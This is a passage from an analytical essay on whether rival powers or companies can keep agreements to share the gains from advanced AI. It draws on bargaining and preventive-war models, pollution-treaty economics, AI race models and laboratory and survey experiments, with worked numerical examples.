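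The treaty did not lapse in 1991, though. A party that wants different terms has to ask for a conference, and the old terms apply until the parties agree on new ones. If an agreement has an expiry date instead, a party that has become stronger can wait for it to run out. A review clause therefore gives a weakened party better legal protection than an expiry date does. But if one party could take everything at stake with little effort or risk, its rivals' right to the old terms wouldn't stop it.

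Staged terms, such as a first deal covering 20 years, are more exposed because the parties may race for advantage before the renewal, as Forethought warns. How hard they race depends on their patience. If their discount factor δ is 0.9 per year, the first 20 years contain 88 per cent of the value of a permanent stream of benefits, so the renewal hardly matters. If δ is 0.98, those years contain only a third of the value, and both parties have good reason to start preparing for the renewal as soon as they sign. But patient parties are also the most likely to keep their promises during the first term. If one party makes a lasting gain in that term, staging only determines when it can use that gain to demand better terms.

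### Retaliation and machines that enforce

Forethought's other proposals are meant either to prevent a lasting gain or to impose losses on whoever exploits it. The simplest is for both sides to grow in step and to retaliate against small breaches. This works only if each side can see what the other has, no single breach can be decisive, and both care enough about the future. Keeping such a balance may even require both sides to stay vulnerable, as they did under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences so that each had less to gain from breaking away.

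*Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) gives this approach some theoretical support. If states have complete information and can negotiate over the sources of their power, as they do when they create demilitarised zones, shifts in power never lead to war. So if war does occur, such negotiations must have been impossible or too burdensome. For AI, the sources of power might include chips, data centres and access to the strongest models. But balanced growth works only by preventing a lasting gain, and once a party has broken away, the others can no longer retaliate.

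Self-commitment devices are meant to work even then. Each side could hand some decisions to an AI system built to retaliate even when retaliation no longer served any purpose. Forethought compares this to "Dead Hand", a mechanism for ensuring a nuclear response, except that the AI system could also respond proportionately to a small breach. Alternatively, each side could install a system that would damage that side's own assets if it broke the deal. In the example of the United States and China, the threatened damage would have to be at least half of what the winner held. Such a device could still bind the winner after a lasting gain if the winner were unable to remove it. That is a lot to assume, because the device would be on the winner's own territory and the winner would probably have the best AI for finding a way to remove it. The other side would also have to check that the device worked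 as its owner claimed, which could be as hard as checking for secret programmes.

A third proposal is an impartial military, built by both powers and run by AI, that would be strong enough to deter either from breaking the deal. In the past, such a force would have been the most valuable thing to capture. Forethought hopes that an AI designed by both sides could be tamper-proof and easy to verify. The force could then hold a permanent winner to its promise, as long as it grew at least as fast as the winner. But this enforcer would itself be a shared AI, so the two powers would first have to agree on its objectives, which would raise all the difficulties of the original bargain.

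The partners could also merge their programmes until neither could do without the other. The members of the European Union gradually combined their trade policy, competition rules and, in many cases, currencies, partly to make conflict less likely. For a shared AI this seems the most promising of the remedies, because a partner that couldn't run the system alone would lose much of its gain by leaving. But if one partner's gain is lasting, the remedy works only while each still depends on the other. If the AI becomes good enough to replace what the weaker partner contributes, the stronger one can leave.

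The parties may find it easier to accept any of these devices while they don't know who will gain. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a state which expects to become more powerful gives something up when it agrees to terms that make leaving costly. While both sides are equally uncertain, neither has more reason than the other to expect to gain power, and each is as likely to need the protection of such terms as to resent them. Once a forecast favours one side, that side will want to be able to leave easily. Two powers that can't yet tell who will gain might therefore do better to agree on how hard it will be to leave before they negotiate the shares.

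## Does better forecasting of the gains make breakdown more likely?

Two powers can settle the terms of exit on an equal footing only until someone produces a forecast that both believe. Forecasting therefore seems to threaten any agreement that rests on ignorance, but it can do two different kinds of damage. A forecast can leave people without protection they all wanted, even though nobody fights and nothing is lost in total. It can also give one side a reason to break off a deal while it still can.

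### News that spoils insurance

*The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) describes a community that would pay an expert to keep quiet. Its members own claims to next year's corn, and some will do well in one kind of weather and others in another. They dislike risk, so they want to trade claims before they know the weather. If the expert announces it before the market opens, half the claims become worthless and nobody will accept them in exchange. The announcement adds a risk about who will be rich without changing the amount of corn.

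In Forethought's smaller example, two people can share and get 62.5 units each, or take a gamble that each values the same as a guaranteed 56.25 units. If they hear the gamble's result before agreeing to share, the winner won't share. Each would therefore give up as much as 6.25 units, a tenth of their share, to stop the announcement.

Hirshleifer thought it more realistic to assume that people have already traded by the time the news arrives, in which case the news does no harm. News can also be useful if people have yet to decide what to produce. Farmers, for example, can plant for the coming weather, and this gain may outweigh the added risk. With AI the gain could be large, because a government that knew which industries AI would transform could train people and build power stations accordingly.

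This loss is a poor model of breakdown, though. The two people still have 125 units between them after the announcement, and they would have lost nothing if neither minded risk. A forecast can reduce that total only if it changes what people do.

### A forecast that starts a war

In Fearon's model of preventive war, both sides can see the shift in power coming. Suppose instead that neither knows which way power will move. Both sides are risk-neutral, with a discount factor δ of 0.9, and each would lose two periods' benefits in a war. A's chance of winning is 0.5 today and will change permanently in the next period to 0.8 or 0.2, with equal probability.

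War now is worth 0.5/0.1 − 2 = 3 to B. The value of peace depends on what A will demand later, which is A's new chance of winning plus 0.2. A will demand everything if it becomes strong, and 0.4 if it becomes weak, which leaves B 0.6. B's later share is therefore 0.3 on average, and one unit in every later period is worth 9 units today. If A leaves B everything in the first period, peace is worth 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 to B. This is more than war is worth, so there is room for a deal and B accepts.

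Now suppose that a perfect forecast appears before A makes its first demand, and both sides believe it.

| What both sides know | B's later share | Best peace A can offer B | War now, for B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that the odds are even | 0.3 on average | 3.7 | 3 | Peace |
| A's chance will rise to 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 3 | War |
| A's chance will fall to 0.2 | 0.6 | 6.4 | 3 | Peace |

The risk of war rises from zero to one half, even though the forecast is true and nobody is hiding anything. Each war destroys 4 of the 10 units at stake, so the two sides together lose an average of 2 units because of the forecast.

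The news makes Hirshleifer's farmers worse off because they dislike risk, and it would do so even if every contract were enforceable. A and B are indifferent to risk and lose only because A can't promise to treat B leniently later. A forecast can therefore cause either kind of damage without the other. For example, two risk-averse powers in a race without a commitment problem would lose their insurance but stay at peace.

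Even an imperfect forecast can lead to war. B's best peace is worth 8.2 − 9p, where p is the chance of winning that B expects A to have, so B keeps the peace as long as p is no higher than about 0.58. A forecast moves p up or down from 0.5 without changing its average, and B attacks if p rises above that limit. If the forecast is right 60 per cent of the time, p rises to at most 0.56, and B stays at peace. If it is right two times in three, p can reach 0.6, and B attacks half the time. So a modest improvement in forecasting raises the risk of war from zero to one half, and further improvement doesn't raise it any more.

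Fearon's model understates the danger in one respect. A makes all the demands, so only B might attack to avoid a bad peace. Suppose instead that whichever side becomes stronger makes the demands from then on. Without a forecast, each side expects at least 4.5 from peace, so neither prefers war, which is worth 3. With a forecast, the side about to become weaker can expect at most one good period of peace and then nothing, so it attacks. War is then certain, whichever side the forecast favors.

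### What the result depends on

By the same arithmetic, a forecast can also reduce the risk of war. Suppose both sides think A has a 70 per cent chance of becoming strong. B then expects A's future chance of winning to be 0.62, which is above the threshold for attacking, so without a forecast B attacks at once. With a perfect forecast, B attacks only if it learns that A will become strong, so the risk of war drops from certainty to 70 per cent. Better forecasting makes breakdown more likely only if uncertainty was preventing war in the first place. If fear of A's future strength has already ruled out a deal, learning that A will not become strong may be the only thing that can make one possible again.

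The effect of a forecast also depends on what the two sides are unsure about. If they know that A will gain and are unsure only how much, B often has no good outcome to hope for. When A's chance will rise to either 0.6 or 0.8, for example, B attacks with or without a forecast. Ignorance can still preserve peace when A's chance will either stay the same or rise to 0.6, but it helps most when power could shift in either direction. The political scientists Bas and Schub have tested this prediction against past conflicts. If everybody expects advanced AI to favour the present leader and disagrees only about how much, a forecast may do little harm because peace is already unlikely.

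Binding promises would remove the problem. If both sides learned that A will be strong, they would still prefer a permanent split of 65 per cent for A and 35 for B, worth 6.5 and 3.5, to a war worth 3 to each. The forecast would then change the terms of the agreement but wouldn't prevent one. Fearon adds that B can't bind itself either. If B could commit to fighting later instead of giving in to A's new demands, its position wouldn't weaken, and it would have no need to attack now. Any device that deters leaving or cheating therefore also makes forecasts safer, provided the parties set it up before the forecast arrives.

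A forecast is dangerous only if it reaches the loser while the loser is still strong. Once A's chance of winning has reached 0.8, war is worth nothing to B, so B accepts whatever A demands. News that arrives with the shift is therefore harmless, or at least too late to act on. Earlier warning doesn't help by itself, because B can wait until the last period before the shift and will then face the same choice, 1 against 3. A slower shift does help, as Powell showed. If A's chance rose to 0.8 in four equal steps, B would accept at every step, even if the whole path were published in advance.

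In a joint AI project, the equivalent of attacking is leaving with one's chips, staff and money while the others still need them. A partner that has already handed these over can't respond to an unfavorable forecast by taking them back. But a partner that foresees this may refuse to hand them over, so early contributions protect the project from bad news only if the partners trust it enough to make them.

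### Coalitions before and after the news

Economists who study pollution treaties have found that news about the gains can also make a deal fail without war, by leading countries to stay out. Na and Shin (1998), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, argue that countries form coalitions more easily when they are alike, and that they are more alike before they learn how a problem will affect them. On this argument, negotiations should start early, and better science might even leave society worse off.

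Their model has three countries, which first decide whether to join a treaty and then how much pollution to cut. Every country benefits from every cut, but at different rates, and each pays for its own cuts. Members choose the cuts that are best for the members as a group. Finus and Pintassilgo (2010), in a paper also called *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, extend the model. In their version, the three countries' benefits per unit cut are 1, 2 and 3, but at first no country knows which rate it will have. A country that cuts y units pays y²/2.

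Before they learn, each country expects a rate of 2. If all three join, each cuts 6 units, enjoys a benefit of 2 × 18 = 36 and pays 18, which leaves it with 18. A country that left would cut only 2 units and benefit from the 4 that each of the others still cut. That would also leave it with 18, so it stays. (It is exactly indifferent, and the model assumes that indifferent countries join. Full cooperation is only just stable.)

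After the countries learn their rates, the one with a rate of 1 would bear a cost of 18 for a benefit of 18, leaving it no net gain. If it leaves, it gains 10.5, because the other two still cut 5 units each. That pair then breaks up as well, because the country with a rate of 2 does slightly better alone. The three countries end up gaining 29 in total, instead of the 54 they would have gained if all had joined.

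Cooperation fails in this story because the treaty's terms are fixed and one member discovers that they are bad for it, even though nobody is risk-averse and military strength does not shift. A joint AI project that sets up a common system without arranging how the gains will be divided is in a similar position.

Payments between the countries change the result. The country with a rate of 3 gains 36 from full cooperation and only 22.5 by leaving, so it can afford to pay the country with a rate of 1 the 10.5 it needs. Together, the three countries need 51 to stay and have 54 to share, so full cooperation is a little more secure after the news than before it. Fujita (2005), in *The Effects of Learning on the Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements*, calls Na and Shin's result questionable and similarly finds that, for any number of countries, it makes no significant difference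 whether they negotiate before or after they learn if they can pay each other.

Fujita thinks the response to a defector matters more. If the other members keep cooperating when one leaves, a treaty of all countries fails before learning when there are four or more countries. After learning, it can survive, but only if the countries differ enough. If the others respond by acting only in their own interest, full cooperation is stable for any number of countries, both before and after learning. With the numbers above, a country that left would then get 5.5 instead of 10.5, so it would need a smaller payment to stay.

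Finus and Pintassilgo find that ignorance helps little when there are more than three countries. Without payments, a treaty attracts three members if nobody knows who will benefit most and two if everybody does, even with dozens of countries outside. With payments, ignorance gives the higher total for four to nine countries, and knowledge does for ten or more. More varied countries can save more by sharing out the work, and payments let them keep larger treaties together. Knowledge also helps when the uncertainty is about the size of the common benefit rather than who will get it, because countries can then cut emissions by the right amount. The parties to a shared AI are unsure both how large the benefit will be and who will get it.

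Finus and Pintassilgo also consider countries that sign in ignorance and learn before they act. All three countries join, and they still gain 54. But the country that turns out to have a rate of 1 gets nothing, when it could get 10.5 by leaving. The model assumes that it can't leave, so the result holds if signatures are binding.

Members of a shared AI project can usually keep its products from anyone who leaves, so free-riding on the economic gains is much harder than free-riding on the clean air a pollution treaty provides. But a country outside the project still benefits if its members avoid building something dangerous. Pollution treaties are therefore a better guide to agreements on caution than to agreements on sharing wealth.

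### When fighting brings the news

Fearon left later researchers to work out how fear of decline combines with hidden information. If hidden information is the only problem, a war should end once the fighting has shown each side what the other can do. *Information, Commitment, and War* (Wolford, Reiter and Carrubba, 2011) puts hidden information and shifting power into one model and finds that learning from the battlefield can instead keep a war going.

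The line at 0.58 shows why. Suppose B is fighting A, which may or may not be growing quickly. If the fighting lowers B's estimate of A's future chance of winning to 0.5, B is ready to settle. If it raises the estimate to 0.65, B fights on because it has learned that any settlement would give A time to become too strong. Wolford and colleagues find that a state's war aims grow as it becomes more confident that its opponent will grow unacceptably strong, and that wars can become less likely to end in a settlement the longer they last.

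They also conclude that if a model includes only one of the two problems, the patterns it predicts should appear only when the other problem is absent. This makes it hard to give general advice about openness, because whether better understanding makes a rival more willing to negotiate depends on what the rival learns and on whether power is shifting at the time.

### Knowing who is ahead in a race

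Models of AI races usually include no agreement to break, but they are relevant because they describe what the parties can expect if they don't agree. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams that each want to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by skimping on safety. More teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger. More surprisingly, the danger also increases when the teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities.

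In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model a race between states to deploy a powerful military technology that might cause a disaster for all of them. They find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes a large difference to the chance of winning. They are less sure than Armstrong and colleagues about how information affects risk, because in their model revealing what rivals can do has two opposing effects. One is that states may discover they are far apart in capability and compete less.

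A toy example shows how better forecasting can make breakdown either more or less likely. Two teams compete for a prize of 100. They are either level or so far apart that nothing can change who wins. Each can cut a corner. Doing so beats a level rival that doesn't, but it adds 10 percentage points to the risk of a disaster in which each team would lose 200, an average loss of 20. If the teams are level, cutting a corner raises a team's expected winnings by 50, so both do it. If they are far apart, it gains them nothing, so neither does.

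Now suppose the teams don't know whether they are level. If they put the chance at one in three, cutting a corner is worth about 17, which is less than 20, so both are careful. Telling them whether they are level would make them reckless a third of the time. If they put the chance at one in two, cutting a corner is worth 25, which is more than 20, so both are always reckless. Telling them would then make them reckless only half the time. As in the preventive-war example, information is dangerous if ignorance had kept people cautious, and useful otherwise.

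News about the teams' relative positions may affect agreement and safety in opposite ways. When the teams know they are level, racing is worth only 10 to each, because each expects half the prize and bears the risk from both teams cutting corners. Both would then have a strong reason to merge. When they know that one is far ahead, the race is safe, but the leader expects the whole prize and gains nothing from a deal. News that makes a race more dangerous may therefore make an agreement to avoid it easier to reach, if the parties have time to negotiate and can trust the result.

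*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put pairs of participants in a race, varied the private risk of unsafe development, and tested whether they responded to that risk, to their own attitude to risk or to the state of the race. It found that falling behind drove unsafe development. That would make a public ranking of AI developers more dangerous than the toy example suggests, since in that example a team that is hopelessly behind has no reason to hurry. By contrast, *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) predicts that when states are only moderately hostile to each other, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up.

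### What forecasts can repair

A forecast that would break up a deal between parties with the same odds can make one possible between parties that are both too hopeful. The two AI companies that each gave themselves a 90 per cent chance of winning needed 140 between them to give up a race for 100. Suppose both come to trust a forecast that gives one of them a 70 per cent chance and the other 30. Racing costs each company 20, so it is now worth 50 to the favourite and 10 to the other. They need only 60 between them, which leaves 40 to divide. Any forecast would have the same effect, whichever company it favoured, as long as both believed it.

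A trusted forecast might also give states some of the information about relative strength that they have previously gained by fighting. Fearon suggests that a rising state may seek out a war to show that it is stronger than others realise, and that a state thought to be in decline may fight to show that it is not, because neither has a less destructive way to prove it. The history of artillery seems to fit this account. Tchaouchev (2025), discussed in *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa 2026), finds that uncertainty about cannons fuelled conflict in the fifteenth century until battlefield demonstrations brought states' beliefs together. If tests of AI systems could provide such a demonstration without a battle, that would be a strong reason to publish them.

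Forecasts can also expose bluffs, but only about the things they cover. A good public test will show that a rival has exaggerated its models' abilities, but not that it has exaggerated its willingness to put up with a race, because nobody can measure that willingness by looking at its models. In the earlier example of dividing $100 with an opponent that might be soft or tough, both sides already agreed on the odds of winning, so a better forecast of who would win wouldn't have helped.

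A forecast is perhaps most useful for showing who should compensate whom. In the earlier case, A's chance of winning will rise to 0.8 and B attacks. If A can give away some of the sources of its coming strength, so that its chance rises only to 0.57, B will accept peace. A then gets about 6.9 instead of the 3 it would get from war, so it is better off doing this. Without a forecast, neither side would know which of them needed to give anything away. The payments that rescued the pollution treaty also require the countries to know who gained, because the gainer pays.

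*The IAEA Solution* (2022) models an arrangement of this kind for technology races. The laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology, and in return the leader shares other discoveries. The pact can be self-enforcing, but when the rewards for being first are high, it works only for certain gaps between leader and laggard. Rivals that didn't know how far apart they were would struggle to tell whether such a pact could hold, or how much sharing would be fair.

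Compensation works only if, when the forecast appears, A can give B something that B will still have once A is strong, such as chips or model weights.

### Forecasts that only one side holds

The discussion so far has assumed that everyone sees the same forecasts, but governments and companies also make their own. According to Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, Russia held its 1999 Zapad exercises partly to judge how aggressive its foreign policy should be, and American administrations privately tried to estimate how much political damage war would cause at home before fighting Iraq in 1991 and 2003. An AI company that tests its own models before joint-venture talks is in much the same position.

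Gibilisco and colleagues model a side that can spend resources to learn its own strength in secret before it receives an offer. Suppose A and B are dividing 100, each would lose 15 by fighting, whoever wins, and B's chance of winning is equally likely to be anything from 30 to 70 per cent. If neither side knows more than this, A offers B 35, which is what B expects from a war, and B accepts. If both know B's exact strength, A offers what B would expect from a war at that strength, and B again accepts. But if only B knows, A's best offer is 45, and B refuses it whenever its chance of winning is above 60 per cent, which happens a quarter of the time.

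Making such tests more expensive can raise the risk of war before removing it. The risk is 25 per cent when learning is free, but near 40 per cent when it costs B slightly less than 5. At that cost, B learns its strength about four times in five and fights in about half of those cases, because A's offer is close to 35. If learning costs more than 5, B doesn't bother, and there is no war. A test is most valuable to B when A makes a low offer that B would only just accept, because the result is then most likely to change B's decision. A can't see whether B has run the test.

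Secret learning can also prevent a war. When B's strength is very uncertain compared with the costs of fighting, A may make an offer so low that only an opponent that knows it is weak would accept it. B refuses this offer if it hasn't run the test, but accepts if it has and the result was bad.

The same comparison comes out differently when power is about to shift. In the preventive-war example, a forecast that only B hears is as dangerous as a public one, because B attacks when the forecast is bad for B, and A could not make a better offer even if A knew the forecast too. If only A hears the forecast, A will want to hide news that it is about to become strong. A can make the same first demand whatever it has heard, and B, still expecting even odds, can accept.

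| Who knows the forecast | Risk of war when B's present strength is in doubt | Risk of war when power is about to shift |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | None |
| Both sides | None | 50% |
| Only B | 25% | 50% |
| Only A | None, if A hides it | None, if A hides it |

A public forecast can thus settle a quarrel about who is stronger now, but it causes one if it shows who will be stronger later. Forecasts of who will gain from a shared AI are mostly about future strength, although the same test results may well reveal current strength too. The peace in the last row of the table is fragile, because it lasts only while A keeps the forecast secret. B would attack if someone leaked it in time. EA Forum's *AI race* raises a related worry about the race models, which is that teams who come to believe ignorance is safer may adopt a culture of secrecy that makes it harder for them to trust each other.

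It is also hard for everyone to stay ignorant, because a private forecast is so valuable to whoever has it. In Hirshleifer's example, everyone will have 200 units of corn after a good year and 80 after a bad one. Someone who secretly learns that the year will be good can sell their claims to bad-year corn while others still want them, and end up with 333 units. If everyone learns it at once, prices change and everyone ends up with 200, as they would have anyway. People will therefore spend heavily on private forecasts that are worth nothing to the group.

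The parties also won't always want to suppress public forecasts. Hirshleifer compares research to horse racing. Suppose a race costs $100 to stage, and identifying the fastest horse is worth only $5 to society. An owner who is sure of their own horse might expect to win $90 in bets, which isn't enough to pay for the race. But several owners who are each sure of their own horse will gladly split the cost. Two governments that each expect to be proved right about AI might support a decisive test for the same reason.

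Even without such disagreement, one side may prefer to know. In the preventive-war example, A doesn't have to offer B a peace worth 3.7. When there is no forecast, A can demand 0.7 in the first period, leaving B with the 3 it would get from war and keeping 7 for itself. With a public forecast, B gets 3 from war if the news is bad and 5.4 from peace if it is good, an average of 4.2, while A's average falls to 3.8. B is therefore better off with the forecast, even though it brings war half the time. A would like B to agree to do without it, but the most A can credibly offer is 3.7, less than the 4.2 B expects with the forecast. B would therefore refuse a pact to remain ignorant, and if it did sign one, it could still commission the forecast in secret.

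## What do wars and laboratory experiments show?

A forecast can start a war only if governments estimate how strong their rivals will become and act on the estimate. German leaders seem to have done so in 1914. But the balance of power shifts all the time, usually without a war, so a few famous cases can't show how dangerous an expected shift is, or whether doubt about it reduces the danger. Political scientists have looked for answers in past wars and in experiments where students or survey respondents face small versions of the same bargain.

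### What leaders expected

The theory concerns how strong states expected their rivals to become, but historical records show how strong those rivals actually became. The two can differ because, as the theory implies, a successful preventive attack stops the rise that provoked it. A researcher who looks only at later strength will see a victim that never grew strong, and will miss that the attacker acted out of fear that it would.

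Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, use a statistical model that predicts future power to estimate, for pairs of states, each state's expected chance of winning a future war against the other. When one state's chance goes up, the other becomes more likely to start a war against it.

Fearon's model predicts this pattern, but so might his other explanation of war. When power is changing quickly, each side may find it harder to judge who is currently stronger, so private information could cause wars at the same times. A statistical forecast is also only a proxy for leaders' beliefs. In 1904, the Russian and Japanese governments had such different views of Japan's army that no single forecast could have matched both.

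Wars are also so rare that a power shift can raise the risk of war and still leave it unlikely. If two states had a one in a thousand chance of going to war in a given year, a power shift that tripled the risk would still leave a 99.7 per cent chance of peace. The same fear might end joint AI projects far more often, since leaving a project is less drastic than going to war, but we can't estimate how much more often by counting wars.

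### Shifts that are hard to foresee

The course text *Commitment Problems*, following a 2023 book by Christopher Blattman, describes the dangerous shifts in power as those that seem both large and inevitable. Many real shifts don't look inevitable beforehand.

Bas and Schub (2017) build this doubt into a model of war in *Peaceful Uncertainty*. States in the model estimate future shifts in power from their own and their adversaries' past and present capabilities, and they keep updating those estimates. Shifting power still causes wars, but fewer than in models that assume states can foresee these shifts, so a sudden change in one side's favour threatens peace less than earlier theories suggested. Bas and Schub also find support for the model in tests on power shifts and wars between states.

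Fearon's game shows one way this could happen. In the first example, where A's chance of winning starts at 0.30, B attacks if it expects that chance to rise to about 0.35 or more. Suppose the chance will rise to 0.38. If B knows this, it attacks. But if B judges from experience that the chance is just as likely to stay at 0.30, it expects 0.34 on average and accepts a deal.

B keeps the peace here because it underestimates A. If A were going to stay at 0.30 and B wrongly expected 0.38, B would attack needlessly. So this kind of uncertainty prevents wars only if governments tend to assume that things will stay roughly as they are. Governments that have watched AI improve rapidly for several years may not assume that about AI.

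Dong (2024), in *Essays on Power Shifts, Information Uncertainty and International Conflict*, tests the role of doubt more directly. Dong estimates how unsure states were at the time about future military power, and uses this to measure the uncertainty around each expected shift. Large shifts make states more likely to start wars, but the effect weakens as the uncertainty grows. This suggests that the same expected shift is more provocative when people are surer of it, so better forecasts may not calm a race.

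Fearon's model doesn't readily explain this result. In the model, a risk-neutral B cares only about the average of A's possible future strengths, as long as none of them would let A demand everything. More uncertainty around the same average therefore shouldn't change B's decision. But real leaders may hold back because war is hard to undo. If the shift in power is slow enough, it may be worth waiting to see whether it happens, as it was for Arrow and Fisher's developer deciding whether to build on the wilderness.

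Measurement error could also explain this result. When the future is hard to predict, researchers probably estimate leaders' expectations less accurately, and a badly measured cause tends to look weaker than it is. The effect of expected shifts could therefore seem weaker when uncertainty is high, even if the leaders themselves were confident.

Doubt can also help the rising side at the other's expense. In another chapter, Dong models a rising state that stalls negotiations. Its rival tolerates the stalling because it can't tell it from ordinary delay, and by the time talks resume, the shift in power is complete. There is no war, but the declining state has lost its chance to bargain from strength. A company could similarly stall talks about a joint AI project while it trained its next model.

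When there are more than two states, it is also uncertain who will join a war. *When Does War Transpire?* (Chicago Policy Review, 2017) summarises a study's argument that war is less likely when its outcome is harder to predict. Studies of two states had concluded the opposite. If power is spread evenly, any third state that joins in could change the result. A dominant state can expect to win whoever joins in, so it is more willing to fight. This argument is about who would win a war today, so it doesn't show that uncertainty about future power has the same effect. It also links uncertainty to an even spread of power, which makes it hard to tell which of the two keeps the peace.

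### Playing Fearon's game for money

In a laboratory, the experimenter can set the players' expectations instead of guessing them. In Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future*, 72 students played Fearon's game in 2009. In each round, player A offered player B a share of a point worth one dollar. If B refused, both lost 0.2 points, and a computer drew a winner who received the whole point in that round and every later one. Both players knew that A's chance of winning the draw was 30 per cent in the first round and 70 per cent from the second round on.

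Half the students played short games, in which each round had a 30 per cent chance of leading to another, and half played longer games, in which the chance was 70 per cent. Longer games should make breakdown more likely here, because B has more to lose from dealing with a stronger A, even though people often cooperate more when they expect to meet again. The first two rows of the table follow from Fearon's formulas.

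| | Short games | Long games |
|---|---|---|
| What B can expect from refusing at once | 0.80 | 2.13 |
| Best peace A can credibly offer B | 1.07 | 1.56 |
| Predicted refusals of the first offer | None | All |
| Actual refusals, once players had practice | 51% | 63% |

The difference between 51 and 63 per cent is in the predicted direction, but it is much smaller than the model implies. If the length of the game made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large in that direction about 8 per cent of the time. The evidence is stronger if we leave out offers of less than half, which players nearly always refused in both versions. Of the remaining offers, B refused 45 per cent in the short games and 61 per cent in the long ones.

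B often refused in the short games, where a deal was possible, partly because A offered too little. B needed about 0.73 in the first round to make up for its weakness later, but A's offers averaged 0.56 in the first half of the experiment and 0.63 in the second. Many of the refusals were therefore sensible. A's offers improved with practice, but governments that negotiate over a shared AI may get only one attempt.

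Both players always knew how power would shift, so Tingley's result concerns fear of decline and doesn't show how ignorance would affect bargaining. A small change to the long game would test that. Suppose A's chance of winning will move from 30 per cent to either 70 or 10 per cent, with equal odds. If neither player knows which, A can offer B a peace worth 2.26 points, more than the 2.13 B expects from refusing, so they should settle. If the computer announces A's new chance before the first offer, B should refuse whenever it is 70 per cent. By Fearon's reasoning, the announcement alone would raise the rate of breakdown from zero to a half.

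Another laboratory study separated the two main explanations of failed bargains, commitment problems and private information. Commitment problems sharply increased conflict, but once power was shifting, adding private information made no significant difference. An examination of Japan's decisions on the eve of the Pacific War led to a similar conclusion. These findings support Powell's view that disclosure won't help much when the real obstacle is a coming shift in power. They don't show that secrets are harmless, because if the shift has already led most pairs to fight, private information can't add much conflict.

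### Would people use their new strength?

The commitment problem depends on the rising side taking advantage of its strength, or at least on the other side expecting it to. In *Rising Power on the Mind*, Tingley examined both possibilities by surveying Americans recruited online in late 2013 and early 2014.

In the first survey, 1,372 people read about an island divided between the United States and another country. The other country was going to become either slightly or much more powerful, and it proposed to take over a small part of the American territory. People were more likely to reject the proposal, and so to accept a conflict, when they expected the larger shift in power. But when they read that both countries would publicly agree to the new division, the size of the shift no longer made a significant difference.

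In Fearon's model, such a promise should reassure nobody. But in explaining their answers, respondents who had read about a public agreement expressed less worry that the other country would exploit its strength later.

In the second survey, Tingley reversed the positions and asked 1,388 other people whether the United States, which had become stronger since the island was divided, should now demand more. Most said no, although respondents were more willing when the gain in strength was larger. Even this much support appeared only because Tingley had told them that many Americans disliked the existing division, and support for changing it disappeared in a separate experiment without that statement. Some respondents argued that the United States should keep its agreements, and others that being stronger didn't make it right to take more.

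People therefore seem to fear that other countries will do things most of them would not want their own country to do. If governments think the same way, some preventive wars and abandoned projects would result from mistaken fear, and a public promise might help even if nobody could enforce it. But the survey was about an imaginary island, so respondents gave up nothing by choosing restraint. A government that had won an AI race and owed half the gains to its rival would have much more reason to find an excuse not to share them, and the respondents might well vote for leaders who offered one.

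### Choosing a principle without knowing one's place

The best-known claim about ignorance is that it leads people to choose fair rules. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 2,508 people in five online studies. Each participant joined a group of four who harvested trees for a bonus, in fields that ranged from very poor to very rich. Participants chose whether an AI assistant would help the worst-off members or maximize the group's total harvest by helping those with the richest fields. Some chose before they knew which field they would have, and the rest chose afterwards.

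In four of the five studies, people who didn't know their field were more likely to choose the principle that helped the worst-off. The table gives the effect as an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' odds of choosing that principle. For example, if half of those who knew their field chose it, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that 72 per cent of the others did.

| Study | Participants | What was different | Odds ratio |
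|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | The basic game | 9.3 |
| 2 | 890 | A larger repeat | 2.6 |
| 3 | 891 | Players harvested the trees in a live game | 2.2 |
| 4 | 253 | Players knew that the other members were bots | 4.5 |
| 5 | 235 | The principles were labelled only "A" and "B" | No significant effect |

The two largest studies give the best estimate of the effect's size. The ratio of 9.3 comes from a small sample, and the true figure could plausibly be from about 3 to 38. The fifth study is a warning for anyone drafting a treaty. When participants saw a chart of what each principle would do but had no description in words, not knowing their field no longer had a clear effect on their choice.

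Weidinger and colleagues also asked why people chose as they did. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness accounted for 51 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitude to risk accounted for 6.5 per cent. This seems to be weak evidence against Forethought's argument, in which two powers share the gains because both dislike risk. The largest harvesting bonus was £1.50, and few people worry much about losing that. People also gave their reasons after they had chosen, when fairness may have sounded like a better explanation than caution.

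Experimenters who study war argue that small stakes matter less than they seem to, because the models depend on the relative size of the payoffs, not their absolute size. This is a fair defence of the experiments on shifting power, whose predictions hold even if nobody minds risk. It doesn't work for insurance, whose value depends on how much worse a large loss is than a small one.

### Keeping to the choice

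After the game, Weidinger and colleagues gave each participant a new field at random and asked which principle they would choose for another round. Some people who had benefited from their first choice would now lose by it. In the second study, among those people who had first chosen to help the worst-off, 66 per cent of those who had chosen without knowing their field made the same choice again, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known it.

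This difference may not show that a veil makes agreements last, because the two groups could have contained different sorts of people from the start. Someone who knows they have a poor field may choose to help the worst-off out of self-interest, and will naturally change their mind when they get a rich one. People behind the veil had no such reason to favour either principle.

Not knowing one's field didn't make every choice last. People stood by the principle of helping the worst-off, but among those who had chosen to collect as many trees as possible and then received a poor field, only 29 per cent of the veil group kept to their choice, compared with 33 per cent of the others.

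About a third of the veil group gave up even that principle when it no longer suited them, in a round that was only hypothetical. In the live version of the game, helping the worst-off meant helping the two members with the poorer fields, which left the other two with a reason to object. If both had to consent, and each independently had a 66 per cent chance of doing so, the group would keep the principle only 44 per cent of the time. So even if most people who choose a fair rule are willing to keep it, the agreement could still usually fail.

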